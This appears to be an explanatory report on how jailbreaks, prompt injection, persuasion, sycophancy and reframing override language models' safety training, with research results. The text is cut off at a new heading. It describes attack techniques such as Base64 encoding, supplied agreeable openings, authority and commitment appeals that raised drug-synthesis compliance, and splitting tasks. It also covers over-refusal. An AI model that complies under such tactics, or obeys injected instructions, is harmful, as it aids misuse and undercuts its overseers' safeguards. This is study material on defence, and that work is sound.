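# How the safety training of language models is overridden, and how to tell the failure modes apart

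## What safety training teaches and what counts as overriding it

A large language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, by computing how likely each possible next word is given the text so far and picking one. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Their developers train the models to decline or limit help with some tasks, such as building a weapon or defrauding someone. This part of the training is called safety training.

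Safety training works better on plain requests than on the same requests made in other ways. A model that refuses when a person asks outright may comply when the same person flatters it, puts the request into a story or lays it out in an odd format. An override occurs when a model complies with a harmful request that it refuses when asked plainly. This report covers overrides that need only text. Someone who can change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, has more direct ways to remove its refusals.

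### How a text predictor comes to refuse

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gives the model the start of a passage from an enormous body of text and adjusts the model to give more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Much of this text comes from the internet, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model can also pick up biases and toxic language. At this stage the model will continue any input and is not yet an assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, explains that further training on conversations confines the model to playing one participant, the assistant.

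The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. For an ordinary prompt the example is a useful answer, and for a harmful one it is a refusal. Training minimises a penalty, the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model assigns, x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the example reply. The penalty is larger when the model gives low probability to the example's next token. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), earlier work found that refusals making up only about 5% of the examples were often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. But *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, cites evidence that excessive safety tuning leads to over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) expresses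 the trade-off as a number α between 0 and 1, which multiplies the penalty on harmful prompts, while 1 − α multiplies the penalty on ordinary ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of imitating examples, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model trained on people's choices between competing replies. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined RLHF with supervised examples. A common objective is to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where r is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and the KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of an earlier reference model, π₀. This penalty, weighted by β, keeps the model close to its old behaviour even when the reward favours refusing. A newer method, direct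 preference optimisation, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

Written rules now guide much of safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how two Claude models were trained, after pretraining, towards the values in a document the company calls a constitution. The card also mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Safety training shapes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place.

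What a model learns in safety training may not carry over to new situations. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. A model that had only learned to refuse requests containing certain alarming words would do well on many safety tests but fail as soon as someone made a harmful request in other words.

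### Roles and the ranking of instructions

A chat model reads text from several sources, and the application marks each message with a chat role to show which source it came from: system for the operator's standing instructions, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's own replies, and tool for material that a program returns, such as a web page. OpenAI adds a developer role for the company that builds a product on its models.

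When instructions conflict, the model should follow the instruction hierarchy, an intended ranking of these roles. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training dataset from OpenAI, ranks system above developer, developer above user and user above tool. Its formal definition starts with all possible replies and goes through the roles from highest to lowest, keeping only the replies that satisfy each role's instructions. If no replies would remain, that role's instructions are ignored. In symbols, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ unless this intersection is empty, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, where Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy role i's instructions and Bᵢ is the set that remains after role i.

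In their example, a system message forbids revealing a PIN and a user asks for it. The system message rules out every reply containing the PIN, and only those replies would satisfy the user, so the model should disregard the request. If the user had asked for an answer in French, many replies would have satisfied both the system message and the user, so the model should have answered in French.

OpenAI's ranking goes further at both ends. "Root" rules are at the top, and no message can override them, not even a system message. Tool output, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages are at the bottom, and have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it.

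All this describes what developers want, but actual models vary a good deal. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and in others the role made no difference. The conflicts concerned formatting, vocabulary and style, so it is unclear whether models would split the same way where safety is at stake.

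The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that the user designs to cause an override. In prompt injection, the model wrongly obeys instructions that sit in outside content or pose as coming from a more trusted source. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both in terms of the hierarchy, treating a jailbreak as user text overriding system instructions to be safe, and prompt injection as tool text overriding the user.

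The description fits injection well but jailbreaks only loosely, because the rule that a jailbreak defeats may not appear in the conversation. A user who asks for weapon instructions in an empty chat contradicts no earlier message, and the model's reason to refuse comes from its training. Injected instructions need not be harmful in themselves. In one of OpenAI's examples, a pasted article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for a social security number and forward what the assistant finds. Searching the email would be an ordinary task if the user had asked for it, but here the instruction comes from the article.

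Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with under a given attack. The rate depends on what they count as compliance. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) counts replies judged to contain harmful content, while other studies count any reply that stays on the forbidden topic, even if it is inaccurate. Researchers also need to compare the rate with how often the model complies with the same requests without the attack, because a high rate may only mean that the model would have answered anyway.

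### Refusals that come from outside the model

Some requests are blocked by separate programs that companies run around their models, rather than by a refusal the model learned in training. These programs can stop an exchange before the model answers or while it is writing. In September 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. The two differ only in their safeguards for high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable blocks a virology question that Mythos answers, training cannot explain the difference, because the weights are the same.

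These filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with a classifier that stopped almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. In the company's tests, a revised classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology queries. Anyone who measured the model's caution by its blocked answers would have concluded that it had fallen sharply within weeks, although the revision was to the classifier rather than the model.

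Answers can mislead in the same way. When a classifier stops a request to a Fable model, the system often passes it to a less capable model, so the reply may come from a model with different training. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that the checks cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

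Programmers can tell whether a classifier or the model itself refused a request. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's intervention carries a special stop code, while a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. An attack success rate alone doesn't show which of the two stopped the failed attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, meaning organised attempts to break a system, produced no universal jailbreak that could consistently extract detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is strong evidence about the model with its filters, but only weak evidence about what it would do without them.

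Two kinds of safeguard are not clearly inside or outside safety training. The first is safety instructions in the system prompt. Anthropic found that these improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, an effect that requires both the added text and a model trained to follow it. The second is a filter that uses the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes probes, which are simple classifiers that use patterns in this activity to detect requests that seem harmful. A probe can stop a request that the model would otherwise have answered.

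### The two causes proposed in 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways that safety training fails and used them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Later taxonomies build on their explanation of jailbreaks.

The first failure mode is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In the main example, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model obeys because the instruction is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. A refusal then becomes an unlikely continuation, since refusals seldom follow warm agreement in the pretraining data. On 32 harmful prompts taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, this attack worked on GPT-4 22%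 of the time. With a plain greeting in place of the agreeable phrase, the rate fell to 6%. The comparison supports the explanation, though it amounts to seven successes against two, and Claude refused in every case.

The second failure, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model can understand an input that its safety training did not cover. The example was Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude had evidently learned to read it in pretraining, and presumably few people had thought to write refusals for requests encoded this way. Encoded requests that also demanded an encoded answer succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3% succeeded and 91% had unclear outcomes, mostly because the model could not follow the request.

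Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods of getting models to comply with 32 requests. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. The best combination of techniques raised compliance to 94% on GPT-4, and another raised it to 84% on Claude. For each request, at least one attack worked on each model. The researchers labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality. Both models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

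The two causes have held up better than the numbers, but they do not identify what went wrong in a given case. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request in Base64 and let the model answer in plain text, the success rate fell to 9% on GPT-4 and to zero on Claude. They remark that the part of the answer already written seems to guide whether the model refuses. The cheerful opening exploits the same property, so Base64, their leading example of one failure, depends a good deal on the mechanism behind the other.

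Mismatched generalization also risks becoming true by definition, because every successful attack involves something safety training did not cover. Peláez-González and colleagues try to make the idea more precise by defining the mismatch as the region that pretraining covers and the safety data does not. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions where safety examples exist but are too sparse, and a category for mixed attacks. These definitions are clearer, but an outsider who cannot see a company's training data cannot apply them to its model. Wei and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit, since they could confirm their hypotheses about closed models only indirectly.

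The category "competing objectives", by contrast, is too broad. Peláez-González and colleagues and Shida and colleagues both use it for harmful requests disguised as educational questions. Helpfulness competes with safety if the model detects the harm and answers anyway, but not if the model treats the request as innocent, since safety then never enters into its response. A model that missed the harm needs training to detect it, and that training may do little for a model that detected the harm and still answered.

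Other taxonomies do not classify attacks by cause. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts them first by whether the attacker can see inside the model, and then by technique, such as rewriting the prompt or using a second model to refine it. A defender can use this to learn what an attacker needs, but not which part of the refusal failed.

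### Four things a refusal requires

The finer division below is a working aid, not an established theory. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to do four things.

1. Identify who is speaking. Text can gain authority from its style, position or label instead of its true source, as when a web page imitates a system message. In role confusion, the model internally treats the text as coming from the source it sounds like.
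2. Recognise the harm. Reframing works against this step: it changes the stated purpose, setting or wording of a request and leaves the harmful content as it was.
3. Give the harm more weight than the user's wishes. User pressure works here, through praise, insistence, disappointment or claims of authority that supply no reason why the request is acceptable. A model prone to sycophancy, the tendency to give users the agreement they seem to want at the cost of judgement, is an obvious candidate for this failure.
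4. Keep refusing while writing. If someone else has written the first words of the answer, a supplied opening, the model may simply carry on from them. Ordinary refusal examples offer little practice against this, because the words that precede each word of a refusal are the refusal's own.

Nobody has shown that models go through these steps in order, or that the steps are separate inside the network. Measurements that distinguish recognising harm from deciding to refuse give some evidence about the second and third steps. Some refusals seem to skip the sequence. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request presented in a role-play prompt, but it also refused a harmless control request presented the same way, which suggests that it was reacting to the role-play and not to any harm.

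The type of prompt does not determine which step failed. Role-play can make harm look like fiction, so that the model fails to recognise it. It can also leave the harm obvious but make the instruction to stay in character outweigh it, or start the answer in a voice that would never refuse. A request written as code may hide its content, pass for a trusted configuration file, or leave a half-finished passage for the model to complete. Flattery alone looks like simple pressure, but it is harder to classify when the user also claims a credential. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its models. A model that accepts such a claim may have mistaken who was speaking, judged the task harmless for someone with permission, or doubted the claim and deferred to it anyway, and the reply alone may not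 show which.

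## Deference to a user who pushes

Sycophancy is an obvious possible explanation when user pressure overrides a refusal. There is good evidence that preference training encourages sycophancy, but much less that sycophancy makes models comply with harmful requests. Most experiments use trivia or exam questions, where researchers can easily tell whether a model gave up a correct answer.

### How preference training can reward agreement

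RLHF rewards a model based on human choices, so it can pass any bias in those choices on to the model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, and that all five AI assistants it tested were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when this bias makes a model more sycophantic than it was before. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective, with its penalty β on drift from the earlier model π₀, is

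π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Training scales each reply's original probability up or down according to its reward, r. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. When β is large, so that training changes the model only a little, the share of agreeing replies changes by about Cov(A, r) / β, where the covariance is taken over the original model's replies. In the paper's simpler form, agreement rises if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than the rest. The covariance is p(1 − p) times that gap in reward, where p is the original share of agreeing replies. If half the replies agree and these score 0.2 higher on average, then with β = 1 agreement rises by about 5 percentage points. A slight preference among raters for agreeing replies is therefore enough to increase agreement, and harder optimisation (a smaller β) enlarges the effect.

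The same bias towards pleasing people could weaken refusals, since a refusal disappoints the person who asked. But developers also reward models for refusing harmful requests, which counteracts the bias wherever safety training has examples. The bias would probably matter most where those examples are sparse, or where the user adds an emotional appeal that the examples lacked. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the queries involved deception or illegal acts. The models' approval therefore extended to bad conduct, although approving of something a user did is different from helping them do it.

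### Pressure and evidence

A model that never changed its answer would resist all pressure, but nobody could correct it. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal et al., 2026) therefore splits the desired behaviour into two properties. Let Q be a question, C a passage of evidence, C′ a passage that supports the opposite answer, and P a claim of authority by the user.

- **Pressure independence:** π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q). With the evidence fixed, the distribution of answers is the same with and without the authority claim.
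- **Evidence responsiveness:** π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q). With the authority claim fixed, the answers change when the evidence does.

Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol and supplies a trial report that found liver damage. The model answers that the combination is unsafe. If it changes its answer when the user claims to be a world expert, it fails pressure independence. If the user instead supplies a report that found no damage, and the model still answers that the combination is unsafe, it fails evidence responsiveness.

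Two distributions are seldom exactly equal, so Mohsin and colleagues measure how far apart the answers are in meaning and set thresholds. They count a failure of either property as sycophancy. That is broader than the usual meaning, since ignoring evidence is stubbornness rather than eagerness to please. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to ordinary usage. Its rule requires a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a resulting loss of accuracy, scrutiny or independent judgement. A model that changes its answer because the user gave it good evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third.

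Pressure independence is easy to apply to harmful requests in one respect, since flattery should not change how often a model refuses them. It is harder to decide what counts as evidence for such requests. Mohsin and colleagues treat an argument about how a drug acts in the body as evidence, and "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure. That distinction makes sense for factual questions, whose answers don't depend on who asks, but whether to tell someone the lethal dose of a drug may well depend on who they are. An unverified credential can therefore be both pressure and a weak reason to help, and a model that gives it some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

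### The persuasion experiments

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of persuasion on refusals. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering, for help making six regulated drugs. They tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that applied it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, prompt and drug, or 126,000 in total. Another model scored each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

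Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier related request that the model had already answered | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family tie to the person asking | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A statement that others commonly ask the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous scientist as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
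| Scarcity | A sign that time was running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise for earlier explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour that had cost the user some effort | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so that an effect in either direction would be visible. The control rates therefore do not show how readily these models help with drug synthesis in general.

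The principles closest to pure user pressure had the smallest effects. Praise and a favour each added about 7 points, and neither gives a reason why the request is acceptable. Among the prompts with larger effects, the unity and authority prompts placed the model in a short scenario and changed who was asking. The social proof prompt suggested that the request was normal, which bears on whether it is harmful. The commitment prompt put a compliant answer into the conversation, so the model may just have continued in the same way. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each principle.

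*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), their preliminary study, found a larger effect. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised the compliance of OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini from 33.4% to 72.1%. But that model did not reason before answering, and the request, to insult the user, was easier. Better safety training alone therefore can't explain why the effect fell from about 39 points to 16 in the later study. The models in the later study were not immune to persuasion, though they sometimes noticed the tactic, and one remarked in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up".

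All three models were small and inexpensive, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The closest evidence on newer models concerns facts rather than refusals. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how often models changed their answers to match a user's suggestion, which was correct in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Two models from the same company and generation can evidently differ widely, so the rate for one newer model would be a poor guide to the rest.

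### The form of the pressure and the source of the claim

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, found that models gave in less often to users who expressed strong confidence in a wrong answer than to users who simply stated it. If models deferred mainly to please, more insistent users should have succeeded more often. The researchers gave five models questions about images, kept those that each model had answered correctly, and then had a user push for a wrong answer in five ways. A flat statement worked best, with an average success rate of 57.9%, followed by a claim of authority (45.1%), an appeal to what other people think (39.8%), "I believe" phrasing (about 30%) and strong expressions of confidence (about 24%).

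The researchers then reworded each kind of pressure three times. The kind of pressure mattered about twice as much as the wording, and flat statements remained the most effective, though the ranking of the weaker kinds became uncertain. Moving the push to a second message, after the model had committed to an answer, lowered Grok 4.2's average rate from 36.9% to 10.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 40.1% to 51.2%.

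A flat statement puts little social pressure on a model, but it may change the model's answer because the model treats it as information. Shapira and colleagues attribute much of factual sycophancy to models revising their answers in light of whatever appears in the prompt, and sometimes giving a user's bare assertion too much weight. To test whether models were seeking approval, the researchers told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases.

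Models also defer to sources other than the user, often more strongly. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models trivia questions with a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers. In most models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user claiming to be an expert.

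Kumar and Chopra then asked whether the two kinds of deference work the same way inside a model. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a particular pattern across those numbers. The researchers found one direction by comparing activations with and without a source's endorsement, and did the same for a user's endorsement to find another. They then removed each direction and measured how often the model still accepted the wrong answer.

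| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source endorsed the answer | Change when a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the direction for deference to users or to sources mainly affected that kind of deference. The separation was only partial in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced deference to users as much as removing the user direction did. The result for a fourth model was unclear, because removing a direction for its general assistant persona had nearly the same effect on deference to sources as removing the source direction.

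Shapira and colleagues found more overlap. In two small open models, they identified the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. By comparison, two searches for sycophancy weights that used different random examples shared 70–85% of their weights.

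The two studies are compatible if most of the mechanism responds to any endorsement and a smaller part depends on who gave it. In Kumar and Chopra's models, the source and user directions were indeed nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Training a model to resist pressure from users may therefore leave it accepting claims from web pages and tool results too readily.

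Deference to users may have several causes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a stated opinion and content-free pushback, such as asking whether the model is sure, act through different internal mechanisms. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent sign that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise or with validation of a user's moral views. Results about trivia therefore may not apply when a user flatters a model into helping with a crime.

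### Lowering sycophancy and measuring refusal

The most direct test of the link between sycophancy and refusal is *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (September 2026). Wang, Zou and Wu changed how sycophantic three models were and measured whether their refusals changed too. The models were the 2B, 9B and 35B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which have roughly 2, 9 and 35 billion weights. The method had five steps.

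1. **Collect pairs of answers.** Each model answered 1,400 requests twice, once under instructions to be sycophantic and once under instructions to be independent. The requests included bad plans, false premises, appeals for emotional support and some harmful requests.
2. **Find a feature linked to sycophancy.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction in the activations. The researchers chose the feature whose activity was, on average, most elevated in the sycophantic answers.
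3. **Check that it affects behaviour.** They did this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. In the 2B model, adding the direction turned 87.7% of previously independent answers sycophantic. Subtracting it made 57.4% of previously sycophantic answers objective.
4. **Train with the direction switched on.** They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones. Wherever the model was predicting part of an answer, they changed its activations h to h + β·v, where v is the direction and β sets the strength. (This β is unrelated to the one in RLHF.)
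5. **Switch it off and test.** All tests used the trained weights alone.

Adding the sycophancy direction during training supplies part of the sycophancy in the example answers, so the weights have less of it to learn. When the researchers then remove the direction, less sycophancy remains. In their simplified model, the sycophancy produced by the weights changes by −wβ / (w + ρ) compared with ordinary fine-tuning, where w is the strength of the pull towards the examples and ρ is the weights' resistance to change. A negative β should therefore leave the model more sycophantic, and at modest strengths it did.

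On 400 test prompts, the 35B model gave 345 sycophantic answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 131 with β = +5, a fall of 53.5 percentage points. On 296 plainly worded harmful requests, refusals rose from 237 to 242, or 1.7 points. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1. Negative injection raised sycophancy substantially in all three models but barely changed refusal rates. The small effect on refusal is more striking because the prompts used to find the feature and to score sycophancy included harmful requests, which should have favoured a link between sycophancy and refusal.

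As a control, the researchers repeated the training with three randomly chosen features for each model. With the chosen feature at low strengths, the gap in sycophancy between negative and positive injection averaged 36.8 points in the 2B model, 6.5 in the 9B and 41.0 in the 35B. The largest gap for any random feature was 15 points, so the chosen feature was specifically connected to sycophancy. It was not specifically connected to refusal, because random features could match or exceed its gains there. The extra 1.7 points in the 35B model are therefore not evidence that reducing sycophancy helped.

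The researchers then put pressure on the models by adding one of four endings to each of the same harmful requests. The endings were based on praise, trust, dependence or disappointment, and each also included an instruction to answer directly. This time the researchers used stronger injections, with β = +10, +80 and +30 from the smallest model to the largest.

| Model | Version | Refused when asked plainly | Refused under pressure |
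|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Original | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | Ordinary sycophancy training | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Training with injection | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | Original | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Ordinary sycophancy training | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Training with injection | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | Original | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B | Ordinary sycophancy training | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| 35B | Training with injection | 85.8% | 90.5% |

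Ordinary training on sycophantic answers lowered refusal under pressure by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B and 27.7 in the 35B. In the two larger models, refusal of plain requests fell by less than 9 points, so most of the damage appeared only when the user pushed. Injection recovered more than half of the loss in the 9B model and about 95% in the 35B, and with it the 2B model refused more often under pressure than before training.

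This is the best evidence so far that learning to please users can weaken refusal. It is weaker evidence that the sycophancy feature was responsible for the recovery. The pressure test compared the original models, ordinary training and selected injections of the chosen feature, but left out the random features that had been so informative earlier. In the 35B model, strong random injections could reduce sycophancy as much as the chosen feature did, so they might have restored refusal as well. The 2B model also behaved erratically. Its refusals of plain requests fell with β = +5 but rose by almost 34 points with β = +10, which is hard to explain simply in terms of either sycophancy or pressure.

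All three original models refused more often under pressure than when asked plainly. Perhaps the endings, which mention refusal and urge the model not to judge, made the requests look more suspicious. The pressure did not override these models' refusals overall until the researchers had trained them to be sycophantic. The experiment shows that such training can create a weakness, but not how much of the weakness in commercial chat models comes from it.

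Wang and colleagues point out two further limits. They did not measure harm recognition, so they can't tell whether a model recognised the harm and answered to please the user, or had become worse at recognising it. The endings also mixed social cues with commands to comply, so the sycophantic models may have become more obedient to instructions in general. Comparing endings that contained only praise with endings that contained only a command would help to separate sycophancy from general obedience.

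### Training against deference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes reducing deference by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a user's false belief, so that training doesn't raise agreement above its earlier level. The penalty leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. It also doesn't remove any sycophancy the model had before RLHF.

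Another approach is to train on constructed conversations in which the assistant keeps a correct answer after the user objects. But if every example rewards standing firm, the model may learn to ignore the user. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. After fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy examples, three models accepted a user's correct answer only 27.4–46.7% of the time. With the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, the rate was 64.8–79.6%.

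Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when shown a relevant reference. They then used direct preference optimisation to train four small open models on examples of standing firm, examples of updating on evidence, or both.

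In the worst case, training Llama 3.1 to stand firm on a fact-checking dataset cut unsupported changes by 32.9 points but also cut justified corrections by about 50 points. Training it to accept evidence on a set of maths problems raised justified corrections by 15 points, but unsupported changes also rose by 11.7. Combining the two kinds of example helped, but each of the four models still failed to improve on both measures on at least one of the four datasets. Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best at the start, failed on three.

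Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern without any training. System prompts that warned models against sycophancy also made them less likely to accept information from reliable sources. Opus 5, which rarely followed a user's suggestion, followed a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A low sycophancy score can reflect a general reluctance to change answers, including wrong ones.

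The conflict between reducing sycophancy and preserving self-correction may depend partly on how much room a model has to reason. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model can't finish its reasoning. When it has room to finish, sycophancy can be suppressed without suppressing self-correction, and pushback produces more corrections than mistakes.

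Mohsin and colleagues tried to build the distinction into the reward itself. They made 800 sets of prompts on mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion, each pairing a question with two opposing passages of evidence and with authority claims of three strengths. The model first answered without any authority claim, once for each passage, and these answers became the reference points for training. A separate classifier judged whether each later answer agreed with or contradicted the relevant reference answer. The reward combined five parts:

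- **pressure resistance**, for not contradicting the answer given without pressure;
- **context fidelity**, for agreeing with the answer that fits the evidence supplied;
- **position consistency**, for actively taking the side of the evidence when it opposes the user;
- **an agreement penalty**, for vague hedging or endorsing the user's opinion;
- **factual correctness**, on mathematics and physics only.

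The reference answer changes with the evidence, so a model can't score highly by always giving the same answer. Training compared four replies to each prompt and favoured those that scored above the average of the four.

The method's components affected different behaviors. Removing the pressure-resistance component made Llama 3.1's answers shift about five times as much under pressure but barely changed how well they fit the evidence. Removing the agreement penalty sharply increased hedging and agreement, while the other measures held steady. On a separate benchmark, where the prompt suggests a wrong answer without claiming authority, the full method cut sycophancy by 15–17 points in five models. Llama 3.1 still followed the suggestion 55% of the time, down from 71.5%.

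A model that has learned to resist every appeal may also refuse someone whose explanation makes a request harmless. This over-refusal is the equivalent of ignoring good evidence. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue, has the same problem, because someone must decide which cues are misleading. Mohsin and colleagues did not test harmful requests, and their method reduced neither moral sycophancy nor the acceptance of a user's flawed framing. It also did not reduce the effect of emotional appeals on matters of opinion, and the training data had not included such appeals. The endings that Wang and colleagues used rely on emotional appeals, so a model trained only against claims of authority might remain vulnerable to those endings.

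## Harmful requests presented as something else

Reframing changes how a harmful request looks, unlike praise and insistence, which leave the request unchanged. It can get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse in three ways, each involving a different mistake by the model.

A user can hide the harm in a request, for example with a cipher, a rare language or unusual phrasing. The model can then still do the task but doesn't detect that it is dangerous. If this is why the model complied, it should classify the disguised request as safe and the plain version as unsafe when asked to classify them.

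A user can instead make the harmful request openly and supply a purpose that seems to permit it, such as a novel, a research project or a professional need. The model fails by giving that purpose too much weight. It would still classify the request as dangerous, and might mention the danger in its reasoning, but it would answer anyway. If the purpose is removed, the model should refuse again.

A user can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless on their own, or change what the request asks for, such as why a dangerous procedure failed instead of how to carry it out. The model may classify each part correctly and still help with the harmful task, because it doesn't assess the parts together. Such a model would answer the parts if they were sent separately but refuse if they were sent in one request.

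Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tried a simple version of the classification test on 20 models, using dual-use prompts, which have both a plausible innocent use and a plausible harmful one. When a model gave an unsafe answer, they showed it the prompt again without that answer and asked which response was appropriate: unrestricted help, limited help or a refusal. They counted choosing unrestricted help as a failure to detect the risk, and either of the other choices as a failure to act on a risk the model could detect. Both failures were common. Models with similar safety rates could fail for different reasons, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more often detected the risk and gave unsafe detail anyway. The test probably overstates how much the models noticed the first time, since asking about the right response encourages them to look for danger.

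### A change of tense

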